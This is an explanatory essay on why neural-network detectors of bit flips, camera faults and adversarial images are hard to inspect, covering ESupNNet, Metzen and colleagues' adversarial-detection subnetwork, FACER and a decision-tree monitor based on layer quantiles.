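# Why neural networks that detect faults and adversarial inputs in other networks are hard to inspect

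## What a detector network does and what it means to understand one

Neural networks help to drive cars, sort satellite images and read medical scans, and any of them can give a wrong answer with no visible sign of error. One safeguard is a detector, a component that checks the deployed network (the monitored network) as it runs and flags abnormal runs. A detector can be a short list of rules or another trained neural network, called a detector network. A detector network usually returns a score without an explanation, so someone who distrusts the monitored network may have little more reason to trust the detector network.

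In a car, the monitored network might be an object-detection network, which finds cars, cyclists and pedestrians in a camera image and draws a labelled box around each. The image enters as a grid of pixel values and passes through dozens of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the numbers of the layer before. In a convolutional layer, a small filter slides across the image, and its responses form a grid called a feature map. The last layers turn the activations into boxes and labels. Meanwhile, the detector network receives a copy of some of the activations and computes a single number between 0 and 1 from them, such as 0.87. If the number passes a threshold, the car slows down or hands over control. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) presents a detector network of this kind for automated driving. The detector combines features from several layers of an object-detection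 network to predict that network's errors, so that the car can switch to a fallback or alert a human operator.

### Flipped bits, bad images and attacks

Builders of such detectors worry about three kinds of problem. One is a hardware fault, and the standard example is a flipped bit in memory. Computers often store a network's parameters as 32-bit numbers, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. If a parameter is 0.5, flipping the last fraction bit changes it by about 0.00000006, which hardly matters, but flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Meta (2024) lists manufacturing defects, ageing components and environmental factors among the causes of corrupted data, and gives the example of a single flip that drastically alters the output of a ResNet, a common type of image classifier.

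A bit flip can corrupt a stored parameter or a temporary activation, which the next image overwrites (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021, *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*). Memory with built-in error correction catches many single flips but typically cannot repair several at once. It also requires extra computation and chip area, so not every device has it.

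Some faults are easy to spot because they produce infinite values or results that are not numbers, which a simple check can find. Silent data corruption, where a fault changes the output but nothing reports an error, is harder to detect. Meta (2025) describes hardware that miscomputes without leaving detectable traces, often because of silicon defects, and says such errors can go unnoticed for long periods. The problem affects large systems as well as small chips in vehicles. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues) calls it a critical bottleneck for reliability in training large language models, where hardware faults often look just like software anomalies.

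The second concern is degraded inputs. In *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) simulated sensor noise in dim light, blur from an out-of-focus lens and loss of contrast in fog. The monitored network may still handle a degraded image correctly, so a detector that only recognised blur would raise alarms over images that caused no error.

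The remaining kind of trouble is the adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input that is intended to make a network err and that people often cannot see. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Metzen, Genewein and colleagues trained a small detector network to distinguish perturbed images from ordinary ones.

### Learning from labelled runs

A detector network learns from examples of normal and faulty runs, and engineers can produce the faulty ones deliberately. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) shows the whole procedure for image classifiers with a bit flip. Its detector network takes only the classifier's output scores as input, one for each class.

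The researchers start with images that the healthy classifier gets right and record its scores. They then pick a random parameter, convert it to a 16-bit format, flip a random bit, convert it back and run an image again. The run counts as acceptable if the answer is still right and as an error if it is now wrong. The training set is 25% runs with no flip, 25% runs with a harmless flip and 50% errors. For the two classifiers with 1,000 classes, it has 800,000 entries. Training adjusts the detector network's parameters until its score separates the errors from the other runs, and a threshold of 0.5 on that score determines how each run is classified.

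Three rates describe how well the detector works. Recall is the share of real errors that raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal runs that the detector flags, where "normal" in this experiment includes runs with a harmless flip. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. For ResNet-50, a classifier with 1,000 classes, Cano-Páez and colleagues report a recall of 92.3%, a false-alarm rate of 3.8% and a precision of 96.1%. For the smaller MobileNetV3, with ten classes, the figures are 91.5%, 12.0% and 88.4%.

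Precision depends heavily on how common errors are, and half the runs in this test were errors. If a fault instead spoiled one run in 10,000, then in a million runs the ResNet-50 detector would catch about 92 of the 100 errors and raise some 37,900 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 410 would be right. The experiment also used only images that the healthy classifier gets right. ResNet-50 gets about a fifth of its images wrong, and the rates don't measure how the detector would score those.

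This is one reason to ask how a detector decides, as well as how often it is right. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) argues that good results on a test set do not show that a network has learned an adequate solution, because test sets typically miss some of what a system encounters in use, including adversarial inputs.

### Three levels of transparency

Understanding a detector can mean several things. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized researchers for calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he separated several meanings of the term. Three of them concern transparency, or how the model itself works. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) kept his names for these three but changed the meaning of one in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 contributions.

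Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take its input and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The works largely agree on both.

Lipton and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define algorithmic transparency differently. Lipton treats it as a property of the learning algorithm. With a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, but with deep networks nobody can guarantee in advance that training will work on a new problem. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues apply the term to the finished model, and ask whether the user can understand how it gets from an input to an output. They also require that the model can be explored fully through mathematical analysis. Their example, the error surface of a linear model,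 doesn't quite fit their definition because it concerns training.

Suppose a detector receives three numbers about each run: *a*, the largest activation in the last layer; *b*, the average activation in an early layer; and *c*, the contrast of the image. All three are scaled so that normal values lie between 0 and 1. One possible detector is a decision tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no questions. It first checks whether *a* is above 1 and raises an alarm if it is. Otherwise, it checks whether *b* is below 0.1 and, if so, whether *c* is below 0.2. It raises an alarm if both are true and labels the run normal if either is false. Anyone can work through this in seconds, say what each number stands for and follow the route to the verdict. So the tree is simulatable, decomposable and, in the survey's sense, algorithmically transparent. Whether it is algorithmically transparent in Lipton's sense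 depends on the program that built it, so examining the tree alone is not enough to tell.

Now give the same three numbers to a small network with two hidden units, *h₁* and *h₂*:

*h₁* = max(0, 0.8*a* − 1.1*b* + 0.3*c* − 0.2)

*h₂* = max(0, −0.5*a* + 0.9*b* + 0.7*c* + 0.1)

score = σ(1.6*h₁* − 2.1*h₂* + 0.4)

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. For *a* = 1, *b* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.5, the hidden units come to 0.53 and 0.13 and the score to 0.73. That takes eight multiplications and a pocket calculator, so the network passes Lipton's test of simulatability. It does badly on decomposability because nobody can say what *h₁* stands for, and the role of contrast has no simple description either. More contrast raises the score when only *h₁* is active and lowers it whenever *h₂* is active.

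The example also casts doubt on the survey's claim that the three levels are nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues could reply that their definition of simulatability also requires thinking about the model as a whole, which is not the same as working through sums. That seems fair, but it makes simulatability much harder to test.

People can simulate only small models. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which participants could simulate a linear model of property prices with two inputs but not one with eight. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes a study that also asked people to work through small neural networks, with one page of guided arithmetic for each layer. A working detector network is far larger than the models in either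 study. The ten-class version of ESupNNet has layers of 10, 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 and 1 units, so it needs 17,020 multiplications to produce one verdict. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need about 47 hours. Yet this network is tiny by the standards of the field, between 0.3% and 1.1% of the size of the classifiers it monitors.

Decision trees are not always transparent, however. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say that a tree goes from simulatable to decomposable to only algorithmically transparent as it grows and its inputs become more complex. Lipton says that a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a short tree can be hard to understand. *Interpretability in ML*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a tree three levels deep that classifies handwritten digits by the brightness of single pixels. Each step is easy to follow, but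 it is still unclear why those pixels matter.

### The claim about detector networks

Geissler and colleagues reasoned in a 2023 paper that a car user who distrusts an opaque perception system will not trust a black-box fault monitor either. They say that earlier work that trained a secondary neural network as the detector lacks algorithmic transparency and "hence the anomaly decision is not understandable to a human". They add that detector subnetworks for adversarial perturbations, like those Metzen and colleagues built, have the same limits. Geissler and colleagues instead propose a method that uses a decision tree.

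They cite Barredo Arrieta and colleagues for the term, so they presumably mean the sense that concerns how a model gets from input to output. The survey supports the premise, since its overview marks multi-layer and convolutional networks as failing all three levels. But taken literally, the premise seems too strong. A detector network multiplies, adds and applies a threshold, and anyone who has the parameters can follow each step exactly. They still wouldn't understand why these particular calculations should separate faulty runs from normal ones.

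The word "hence" also matters, because a detector could fail all three levels and still allow some understanding of a single decision through a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. Lipton thinks people are interpretable only in this way, since they may decide by one process and explain by another. He also asks anyone making a claim about interpretability to define the term first. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues would have them specify the audience too, because the same details may be clear to one reader and useless to another.

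### What may be hidden, and from whom

Saying that a detector network "cannot be understood" can mean at least four things. The simplest is that someone lacks access to its weights, the numbers that training produced. A car's owner will rarely have them, but the developer always does and can give them to an auditor on agreed terms. Keeping them secret is a choice, and it isn't specific to neural networks, since a manufacturer can also keep a decision tree secret.

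The procedure covers what the detector reads, how many layers it has, which operations it performs and where the threshold lies. Cano-Páez and colleagues publish all of this for ESupNNet, so a reader of their paper knows the procedure without having the weights. An owner who sees only a warning light doesn't know the procedure or the weights.

A detector's inputs may also be hard to interpret. In a detector that reads hidden activations, an input might be the value of unit 212 in layer 40, and the developer may have no more meaningful name for it. Lipton does not count models with anonymous inputs like this as decomposable. Looking up what the unit responds to may not help, because some units respond to several unrelated features, as Räuker and colleagues report. ESupNNet is a partial exception because its inputs are class scores, and a person can understand what "the score for seven" means.

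Even when a detector's inputs have names, they are not enough to explain a particular alarm. Cano-Páez and colleagues give an example with handwritten digits in which a bit flip made a classifier label a five as a seven. When the healthy classifier is given a real seven, its score for six is on average the lowest of the ten. In the faulty run, that score was among the highest, and the overall pattern looked like that of a five. This would be a good reason for an alarm, but people found it by comparing a plot of the scores with averages, in a toy case with no detector network. For larger classifiers, Cano-Páez and colleagues found such relations between classes too complicated to write down, so they trained a network to approximate them.

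The researchers who built that network can compute its every step, but they still have to guess at the reasons for some of its behaviour. When they flipped many bits at once, accuracy on the ten-class problems fell and then rose as the damage grew. They suggest that ten scores may carry too little information for the detector. Keser and Knoll's driving system is a little easier to understand. It learns a weight for each layer it reads, so a developer can see which layers best indicate failure, but the weights don't show what went wrong in those layers.

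So an outsider may lack all four, while the developer has the weights and the procedure but usually doesn't know what the inputs mean or why an alarm was raised. The reason for an alarm matters in practice because the right repair depends on it. After an alarm, Cano-Páez and colleagues advise reloading the classifier's parameters and running the image again, which fixes a flipped bit in a parameter but not a fogged lens or a doctored road sign.

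## A subnetwork trained to recognise adversarial images

Metzen and colleagues, who worked at Bosch's centre for artificial intelligence, tried to train a detector to find perturbations that people cannot see. They had semi-autonomous systems in mind, where an alarm could warn people that someone might be manipulating the system.

They first trained an image classifier in the usual way. Then they made a perturbed copy of every training image and labelled the originals 0 and the copies 1. They froze the classifier's weights so that training the detector couldn't change the classifier's answers. The detector is a small convolutional network that branches off from one of the classifier's middle layers. It takes that layer's feature maps as input and returns a probability *p* that the image is adversarial.

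Training reduces a penalty known as cross-entropy, which is −log *p* for a perturbed image and −log(1 − *p*) for a clean one, where *p* is the detector's estimate of the probability that the image is perturbed. For a perturbed image, the penalty is 0.11 if *p* = 0.9 and 2.30 if *p* = 0.1. A detector that outputs 0.5 for every image has an average penalty of 0.69 and has not learned to distinguish perturbed images from clean ones.

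The copies came from published attack methods. The fast method works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the classifier's error, then shifts every value by the same small amount in that direction. The iterative method takes ten smaller steps. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, and stops as soon as the answer changes. The iterative method and DeepFool each have two versions, which measure the size of a change differently. The ℓ∞ version uses the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ₂ version uses the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

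### How well the detectors worked

On CIFAR10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, the classifier got 91.3% of the clean test images right. The detectors were more than 80% accurate for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate for those that cut it below 10%. The test set had one perturbed copy of each clean image, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Metzen and colleagues say people could not see any difference between the clean and perturbed images in any of these settings.

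They repeated the experiment with larger photographs from ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, including Persian cats, joysticks and stone walls. This time the classifier was VGG16, an older and simpler design. The detector's accuracy was 85% or more, with one exception.

Those figures are for detectors tested on the attack they were trained on. Results on other attacks varied. On CIFAR10, a detector trained on the iterative method also recognised images from the fast method, but one trained on the fast method did poorly on the iterative method. Detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly on the other attacks on CIFAR10. On ImageNet they did well on every attack, and the one trained on the ℓ∞ version was between 81% and 91% accurate on all five. On CIFAR10, a detector trained on either the ℓ₂ or the ℓ∞ version of the iterative method also did well on the other version. On ImageNet, a detector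 trained on the ℓ₂ version was 90% accurate on that version but only 61% accurate on the ℓ∞ version.

Metzen and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. This fits most of the results but doesn't explain why the DeepFool results reversed. A user of such a detector also can't tell from a score of 0.1 whether an image is clean or comes from an attack the detector never learned to recognise.

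### From the image to the alarm

Suppose someone perturbs a photograph of a Persian cat, and the ImageNet detector outputs a 0.93 probability that the image is adversarial. The developer has every weight and wants to know why the detector gave that score.

The detector starts from the output of VGG16's fourth pooling layer. For a standard photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that layer holds 512 feature maps of 14 by 14, or 100,352 activations. Like other hidden activations, they have no labels for what they represent. Even if the developer found that one map responds to fur, the fur is in both the clean photograph and the perturbed copy. The detector has to rely on some slight difference in how strongly the maps respond, which the label "fur" doesn't describe.

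The detector then mixes these activations. It has five convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters, and each layer produces 196 maps. Leaving aside a small output layer, the number of weights is

512 × 196 × 9 + 4 × (196 × 196 × 9) = 903,168 + 1,382,976 = 2,286,144

or about 2.3 million. A single number in the first of these layers is a weighted sum of 4,608 activations, and a single number in the second combines 1,764 results of the first. By the fifth layer, a number near the middle of the grid depends on all 100,352 of the original activations. If the convolutions keep the grid at the same size, one verdict takes about 245 million multiplications. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 78 years, against 47 hours for the bit-flip detector ESupNNet.

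The main difficulty is that the sums, which a computer can do quickly, don't show why the result should indicate an attack. How the subnetwork was trained doesn't explain this either. Training changed each weight in whatever direction lowered the penalty, given all the other weights at that moment. The penalty depends only on the final score, so nothing in training pushed any single weight or map towards a property that a person could describe.

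An individual weight means little on its own. Shuffling the 196 maps of one layer and rearranging the next layer's weights to match would move hundreds of thousands of weights without changing any score. What the detector has learned lies in how the weights work together, and a list of their values doesn't show that.

The detector averages its values over a small grid of positions just before the final score, so a developer could print the values before the averaging to see which parts of the photograph raised the score most. This could be quite informative for a sticker on a road sign. But the fast method changes almost every pixel, so a high value in the upper left corner might only mean that the pattern is easier to detect there.

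A person can check most image classifiers' answers, such as "cat", by looking at the picture. They can't check the answer "adversarial" this way because the photograph looks the same with and without the perturbation. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020), a survey of interpretation methods, lists this as a disadvantage of adversarial examples: people cannot tell what the added noise means or why it changes the prediction. Researchers who have the clean original can subtract it and magnify the difference, but a car's camera doesn't have the original.

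The training label is a further problem because it records which procedure made the image, not whether the classifier's answer is wrong. The CIFAR10 test set has 10,000 images. If an attack cuts the classifier's accuracy to 30%, the classifier still gets 3,000 of the perturbed images right, but the detector is supposed to flag those too. The classifier also gets about 870 clean images wrong, and the detector is not supposed to flag them. ESupNNet's training labels, by contrast, depended on whether a bit flip had made the answer wrong. A score of 0.93 from the detector of Metzen and colleagues therefore means roughly that the activations resemble those of images made by a certain attack method, whether or not the classifier's answer is right.

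### A detector that learned nothing

The exception on ImageNet was the detector trained on images from the ℓ₂ version of the iterative method at its weakest setting. This detector did no better than chance. The setting limits the length of the whole change to 400, which is about 1 in each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, when spread evenly over a standard photograph.

Even such a weak perturbation leaves a usable trace in the activations. Metzen and colleagues also tested the weak images with a detector they had trained on a stronger version of the same attack, with a limit of 1,200, and its accuracy was 78%. This was surprising because detectors trained on large perturbations generally did badly on small ones in their other results.

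The 78% is the detector's accuracy over the whole test set, which consists of 500 photographs and their 500 perturbed copies. The detector was right about 780 of these 1,000 images, much better than the 500 or so expected from guessing. It could have caught 280 of the perturbed images with no false alarms, or all 500 with 220 false alarms, or anything in between.

The two detectors had the same layers and differed only in their weights, so weights that worked existed, but training on the weak images didn't find them. Metzen and colleagues suggest that the patterns were very subtle and that the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, may have got stuck at a poor solution. They add that a different structure, point of attachment or training setting might have worked better.

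Poor optimisation seems a plausible explanation, but memorisation is another. The detector had 2.3 million weights and trained for 500 passes over 10,000 photographs and their copies, so it might have memorised the training images without learning anything that carried over to new ones. The penalty on the training images would help to separate the two, because it would be near 0.69 if the optimiser had got stuck at the start and near zero if the detector had memorised its examples.

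Like the comparison with the stronger version, that check would test the detector's behaviour. Metzen and colleagues had two sets of 2.3 million weights and found out which one was useless by running both on labelled images. It is hard to see how they could have found the defect by reading the weights. Testing worked because they had a second detector for comparison. Without it, they might reasonably have thought that the weak attack couldn't be detected.

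### A hypothesis about class boundaries

Metzen and colleagues explain why detection works by building on Tanay and Griffin's idea about where adversarial examples come from. Natural photographs can be pictured as lying on a thin curved sheet within the space of all possible images. A classifier divides this space into regions, one for each class. If a boundary between two regions runs close to the sheet and almost parallel to it, a very small step off the sheet can move an image into the wrong region. A detector could then work by recognising images that lie slightly off the sheet in the direction of a nearby boundary.

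The subnetwork can only work if attacks are regular, meaning that they perturb similar images in similar directions. Other researchers had found single perturbations that fool a classifier on a large share of images, which suggests some regularity. But they had also found many such perturbations with little in common, so the directions might vary widely. Metzen and colleagues take the success of their detectors as evidence that the attacks they tried are still fairly regular.

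The hypothesis may well explain why a detector could succeed, but any successful detector would fit it about equally well, so it doesn't explain what this one computes. A better test would be to move images off the sheet in directions that don't lead to a boundary. If the detector's score stayed low for those images and rose for steps towards a boundary, that would be evidence about what the detector computes.

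Later work gives the idea partial support. In *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, Li, Wang and Wu (2020) measured how sharply a classifier's error changes when the pixels change slightly. They argue that this sensitivity is higher for images close to a class boundary, and that ℓ₂ attacks tend to leave images there because they minimise the perturbation. On CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, the sensitivity was tiny for clean images and far larger for images from ℓ₂ attacks. For ℓ∞ attacks, they found no clear separation.

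Yet the detectors of Metzen and colleagues recognised images from both kinds of attack, so they probably respond to more than closeness to a boundary. Telling an auditor that "the detector notices images near a boundary" would therefore be too simple. This result doesn't refute the original hypothesis, which concerns the direction of a step off the sheet and allows an image to end up well past the boundary.

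### Later attempts to look inside

Metzen and colleagues suggest that inspecting the detector network might help people understand adversarial examples better, but they leave this to future work. Nobody seems to have published such an inspection of a detector that, like theirs, branches off from a classifier. The closest attempt is probably by Li and colleagues, who worked with separate detector networks. One reads the image itself, and the other reads a map of the classifier's sensitivity to each pixel, which is already a simple kind of explanation.

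Li and colleagues tested whether a detector could locate the pixels that an attack had altered. For each pixel, they calculated how much a small change would affect the detector's error, then set the 5% of pixels with the largest effect to zero. This reduced the attacks' success rate against the classifier from 100% to 63.7%. When they zeroed the top 10% instead, the success rate was higher, between 78% and 79%, which they attribute to the loss of information that the classifier needs.

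The fall suggests that the detector's most sensitive pixels matter to the attack. Blanking a random 5% for comparison would help show whether they matter more than other pixels, because adversarial perturbations can be fragile and blanking any pixels might disrupt some of them. The rise at 10% shows that the measure mixes two effects, since it counts a wrong answer as a successful attack even if the missing pixels caused the mistake. If the map is accurate, it shows people where to look in the image, but they can't see the perturbation there, and the map doesn't show what the detector found.

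*GAT* (2019) reports that detection methods based on a new form of adversarial training are more interpretable. This training changes how the detector learns, so it doesn't help someone who has to inspect an existing detector.

Most research on these detectors has addressed problems other than inspection. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review with its own experiments, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) judge detectors by detection rate, false-alarm rate, training time, extra memory and added delay, but not by whether anyone can explain an alarm. Their main objection to detectors trained on known attacks is that they may miss new ones, which fits the uneven transfer in the original experiments. Detectors of this kind have also failed against inputs that people made with knowledge of the detector.

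The general design is still in use. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists detector subnetworks among six ways to defend a classifier by modifying the model, although the example it describes learns without labelled attacks. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) also attaches trainable networks to a classifier without changing the classifier's weights, and trains them without adversarial examples. Training without them avoids tying the detector to one attack method, but an alarm then gives even less information about the cause, because it shows only that the internal features look unusual.

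*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) stays closer to the original plan, training a detector on labelled clean and adversarial images using features from several layers of a frozen classifier. The aim was to keep using the detector after the classifier is replaced. The main measure is the chance that a random adversarial image gets a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. A detector moved to a new classifier without adaptation got 0.299, which means that it usually gave the clean image the higher score. A detector trained afresh on the new classifier reached 0.840, and the old detector reached 0.877 after being adapted with their method.

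The 0.299 result matters for inspection as well as reuse. The old and new classifiers solved the same task, yet the detector's inputs no longer meant the same thing after the change. If an auditor had spent months working out what those inputs represented, a change of classifier could make much of that work useless. Vashagh and Razavi-Far discuss the computation and data their method needs and its resistance to other attacks, but not how a person might understand an alarm.

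Another recent approach relies on a proof instead of an understanding of how the detector works. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists detectors with auxiliary networks as one of three current families and says that all three have only test results to support them. The paper's own detectors are mathematically guaranteed to reject any ℓ₂ perturbation that is below a set size and changes the classifier's answer. An auditor could check the proof without knowing what any activation stands for, but it covers only perturbations within that limit.

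A small change to the detector's output could also help. In *Learning to Verify* (2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe auxiliary networks on intermediate features as an early method, and instead train a full second classifier, the verifier, to recover the original label of a perturbed image. The verifier flags an image if it gives too little probability to the class that the first classifier chose. On clean CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy is 85.7%, compared with about 93% for the first classifier, and it flags about 5.6% of the images.

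The verifier's weights are no easier to read than those of the branch that Metzen and colleagues trained. But a developer can see which class the verifier rates most probable, so an alarm might show that the first network classified the image as "deer" and the verifier rated "dog" most probable. A person can then check whether the photograph shows a dog. If the verifier spreads its probability over several classes, there may be no clear alternative to check.

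## Detecting bit flips and camera faults: a second network compared with a decision tree

The traditional protection against hardware faults is to run the same calculation on two copies of the hardware and compare the results. *Efficient On-Line Error Detection and Mitigation for Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (Schorn, Guntoro and Ascheid, 2018) calls this very inefficient for neural networks because they need so much computation. The paper's method instead looks for anomalies in the monitored network's intermediate outputs. In simulations with two networks, it reached a recall of up to 99.03% and a precision of up to 97.29% for critical bit flips, and it added at most 2.67% to the computation.

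### Networks that read sums of feature maps

*Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (Gauerhof, 2024) describes FACER, a detector network that Gauerhof and Schorn developed from this method at Bosch in 2020. FACER adds up the activations in each feature map of the monitored network, so each map contributes a single number. This keeps the input fairly short and makes the detector less sensitive to rotation and zoom, which are normal for a moving camera and shouldn't raise an alarm.

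For a classifier of small colour images, there are 5,704 of these sums. FACER rescales each one by its average and spread over normal runs. It then passes them through two hidden layers of 64 units each to a single output, which gives the score. That makes

5,704 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 = 369,216 weights.

The classifier has about 600,000 parameters, so the detector is more than half its size. The detector still takes little compute to run, because it uses each weight once per image, while a convolutional layer reuses its filters at every position. A person can explain how FACER computes any of its 5,704 inputs, such as the total response of one filter in one layer. But nobody has worked out what most of the filters respond to, and every unit in FACER's first hidden layer combines all the inputs.

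Schorn and Gauerhof argue that a simple linear classifier would not be enough, because a plot of the averages for one of their tasks shows that abnormal images changed the average of each sum only slightly compared with its normal spread. The plot doesn't prove this, because thousands of small changes could add up to a clear difference even in a linear model.

The FACER tests covered eight kinds of image corruption at five strengths and used the same ranking measure as the GraphRectify tests, in which guessing gives 0.5. When trained on weak versions of all eight kinds, FACER scored at least 0.99 on each. It was then trained with one kind left out and tested on that kind. It still scored almost perfectly on the four grainy kinds of noise, presumably because the other three look much the same. It scored between 0.80 and 0.91 on blur and low contrast, and only between 0.64 and 0.73 on excess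 brightness.

Brightness changes were also difficult for FACER when Gauerhof and others attached it to a network that detects pedestrians. They suggest this is because street images vary so much in brightness that a dark one may still be darker after strong brightening than a bright one after slight brightening. This explanation seems plausible, but they reached it by looking at the images, not the detector.

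After training only on blur or low contrast, FACER often scored close to zero on grainy noise, meaning it almost always rated the noisy image as more normal than the clean one. Blur and low contrast remove fine detail, whereas noise adds it, so FACER had apparently learned to treat a lack of fine detail as the sign of a fault. A developer could hardly have worked this out from 369,216 weights, but testing FACER on noisy images made it fairly obvious.

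FACER can also give a crude reason for an alarm. The same sums can go to separate copies of the detector network, one each for noise, unknown objects and hardware faults, with different weights in each copy. The copy that raises the alarm then indicates the likely cause. This works only if the hardware-fault copy doesn't raise an alarm when the lens is dirty, and the experiments on noise and unknown objects don't measure that.

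*A Uniform Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a third detector, which uses the average of each feature map in one early layer and the classifier's raw scores for each class. For each class, it fits one sphere around the early-layer averages of normal images and another around their scores. It raises an alarm when an image lies too far from the centres for its predicted class. Fitting the spheres requires only normal images, although Zhao and colleagues used some unfamiliar ones to choose the early layer. Geissler and colleagues class this detector with the other two as a secondary neural network and say that it compresses selected layers with customised convolution and pooling, but the method Zhao and colleagues describe is simpler than that.

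The idea that an image is unlike the normal images of its class is easy to understand. The calculation is less simple because it measures the image's distance from the class by comparing it with stored training examples. With the setting Zhao and colleagues chose, at least about a tenth of the training images serve as examples, which would be 500 or more per class for CIFAR-10. That is too many to compare by hand, but a developer could look up the examples that mattered most, which isn't possible with FACER.

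The detector's threshold was set so that about 5% of normal images raised a false alarm. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the detector flagged between 86% and 97% of images from four unfamiliar data sets, but only 38% of images from one strong adversarial attack. The experiments didn't include hardware faults, so they can't show whether a readable detector would miss more bit flips than a neural network would.

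### Quantiles, bounds and a tree

Geissler and colleagues' detector starts with the same sums as FACER, one for each feature map in a convolutional layer. However many maps the layer has, the detector then keeps only eleven quantiles, which are the values at fixed positions when the sums are sorted by size. They run from the smallest sum to the largest in steps of 10%, with the median in the middle.

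In a layer with eleven feature maps, the quantiles are the sorted sums. Suppose they are 3, 4, 5 and so on up to 13. If a flipped bit turns the 6 into 10³⁰, the sorted list becomes 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 10³⁰. The top quantile is enormous, and the others have moved by 1 or not at all. If noise in the camera instead adds 1 to every sum, all eleven quantiles rise by 1 and none stands out.

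Geissler and colleagues call the first pattern a peak shift and the second a bulk shift. They typically saw peak shifts after memory faults and bulk shifts after input faults. The difference is clearest in the layer where a memory fault occurs, because later layers mix the feature maps and spread the huge value to other quantiles.

The detector also has to know which values are normal. Before deployment, the developers run a random fifth of the training images without faults, and record the lowest and highest value of each quantile in each layer. These become the bounds *a*<sub>min</sub> and *a*<sub>max</sub>. During operation, the detector converts each new quantile *a* into a feature between 0 and 1. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is

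feature = ½ [1 + tanh((*a* − *a*<sub>max</sub>) / |*a*<sub>max</sub>|)] if *a* ≥ *a*<sub>min</sub>

feature = ½ [1 + tanh((*a*<sub>min</sub> − *a*) / |*a*<sub>min</sub>|)] if *a* < *a*<sub>min</sub>

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. If the bounds are 2 and 10, a value of 6 lies inside them, and the calculation is (6 − 10)/10 = −0.4. The tanh of −0.4 is −0.38, which gives a feature of 0.31. A value of 12 is slightly too high and gives 0.60. A value of a million gives 1, to many decimal places. Anything above 0.5 is outside the normal range.

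The feature shows roughly how far a quantile is outside its normal range, but not in which direction. A value of 1.6, which is too low, also gives 0.60. To find out whether the layer was too active or not active enough, someone has to go back to the original quantile.

The object-detection network Yolo has 75 convolutional layers, and taking eleven features from each gives 825 features. A decision tree uses these to classify each run as normal or as showing a memory fault, noise, blur or low contrast. A standard algorithm builds the tree from labelled runs by choosing the feature and threshold that best separate the classes at each step, then prunes branches that add too little.

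### How well the tree works

Geissler and colleagues tested the method on five network designs. Three of them (Yolo, SSD and RetinaNet) detect objects, and the other two (ResNet50 and AlexNet) classify images. Each object detector had one version for everyday photographs (the Coco data set) and another for street scenes (Kitti). The memory faults were single bit flips in a parameter or an activation. The input faults were noise, blur and low contrast, each at three strengths.

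Only silent data corruption counted as an error. For a classifier, this meant a different top answer, and for an object-detection network, it meant more missed objects or more false detections. Random bit flips caused such errors only 1% to 3% of the time. To get enough examples, the researchers ran more simulations with flips only in the three highest exponent bits. The final data had about two faulty runs for each fault-free one.

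When the decision tree could use every feature, its precision was between 93.9% and 97.5% and its recall between 97.1% and 99.1%, depending on the monitored network. These figures are strict because an alarm counted as correct only if it also named the right kind of fault. The most common mistake was falsely reporting noise. Recall was lowest for memory faults, falling to 90.6% for RetinaNet on Coco.

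Most of the features were unnecessary. The researchers ranked them by how much they helped the tree, then retrained it with the best one, the best two and so on. They accepted a smaller tree once it had at least 95% of the full tree's precision and recall. On average, two to four features from two or three layers were enough. The best of these reduced trees detected silent data corruption with about 96% precision and 98% recall, counting a detection as correct even if the tree named the wrong kind of fault.

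The choice of layers fairly clearly explains why a few features work so well. One of the chosen layers is nearly always close to the end of the network, because a memory fault can occur anywhere and a monitor in an early layer would miss a fault in a later one. The other is usually in the first half, where input faults are already visible and a memory fault further on has not yet had any effect. Comparing the two layers helps to distinguish input faults from memory faults. SSD is an exception, since most of its serious memory faults occurred in earlier layers.

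Precision depends on the mix of faulty and normal runs, as it did for ESupNNet. For Yolo on Kitti, the reduced tree has a precision of 92.0% and a recall of 96.8% for silent data corruption of any kind. If the test data has two faulty runs for each normal one, the tree catches about 194 of every 200 faults and raises false alarms on about 17% of normal runs, against about 5% for the full tree. A car that checks ten images a second would then get more than one false alarm a second. The mix is only approximate, and a car could wait for several alarms in a row, but the reduced tree doesn't seem accurate enough to trigger an emergency stop by itself.

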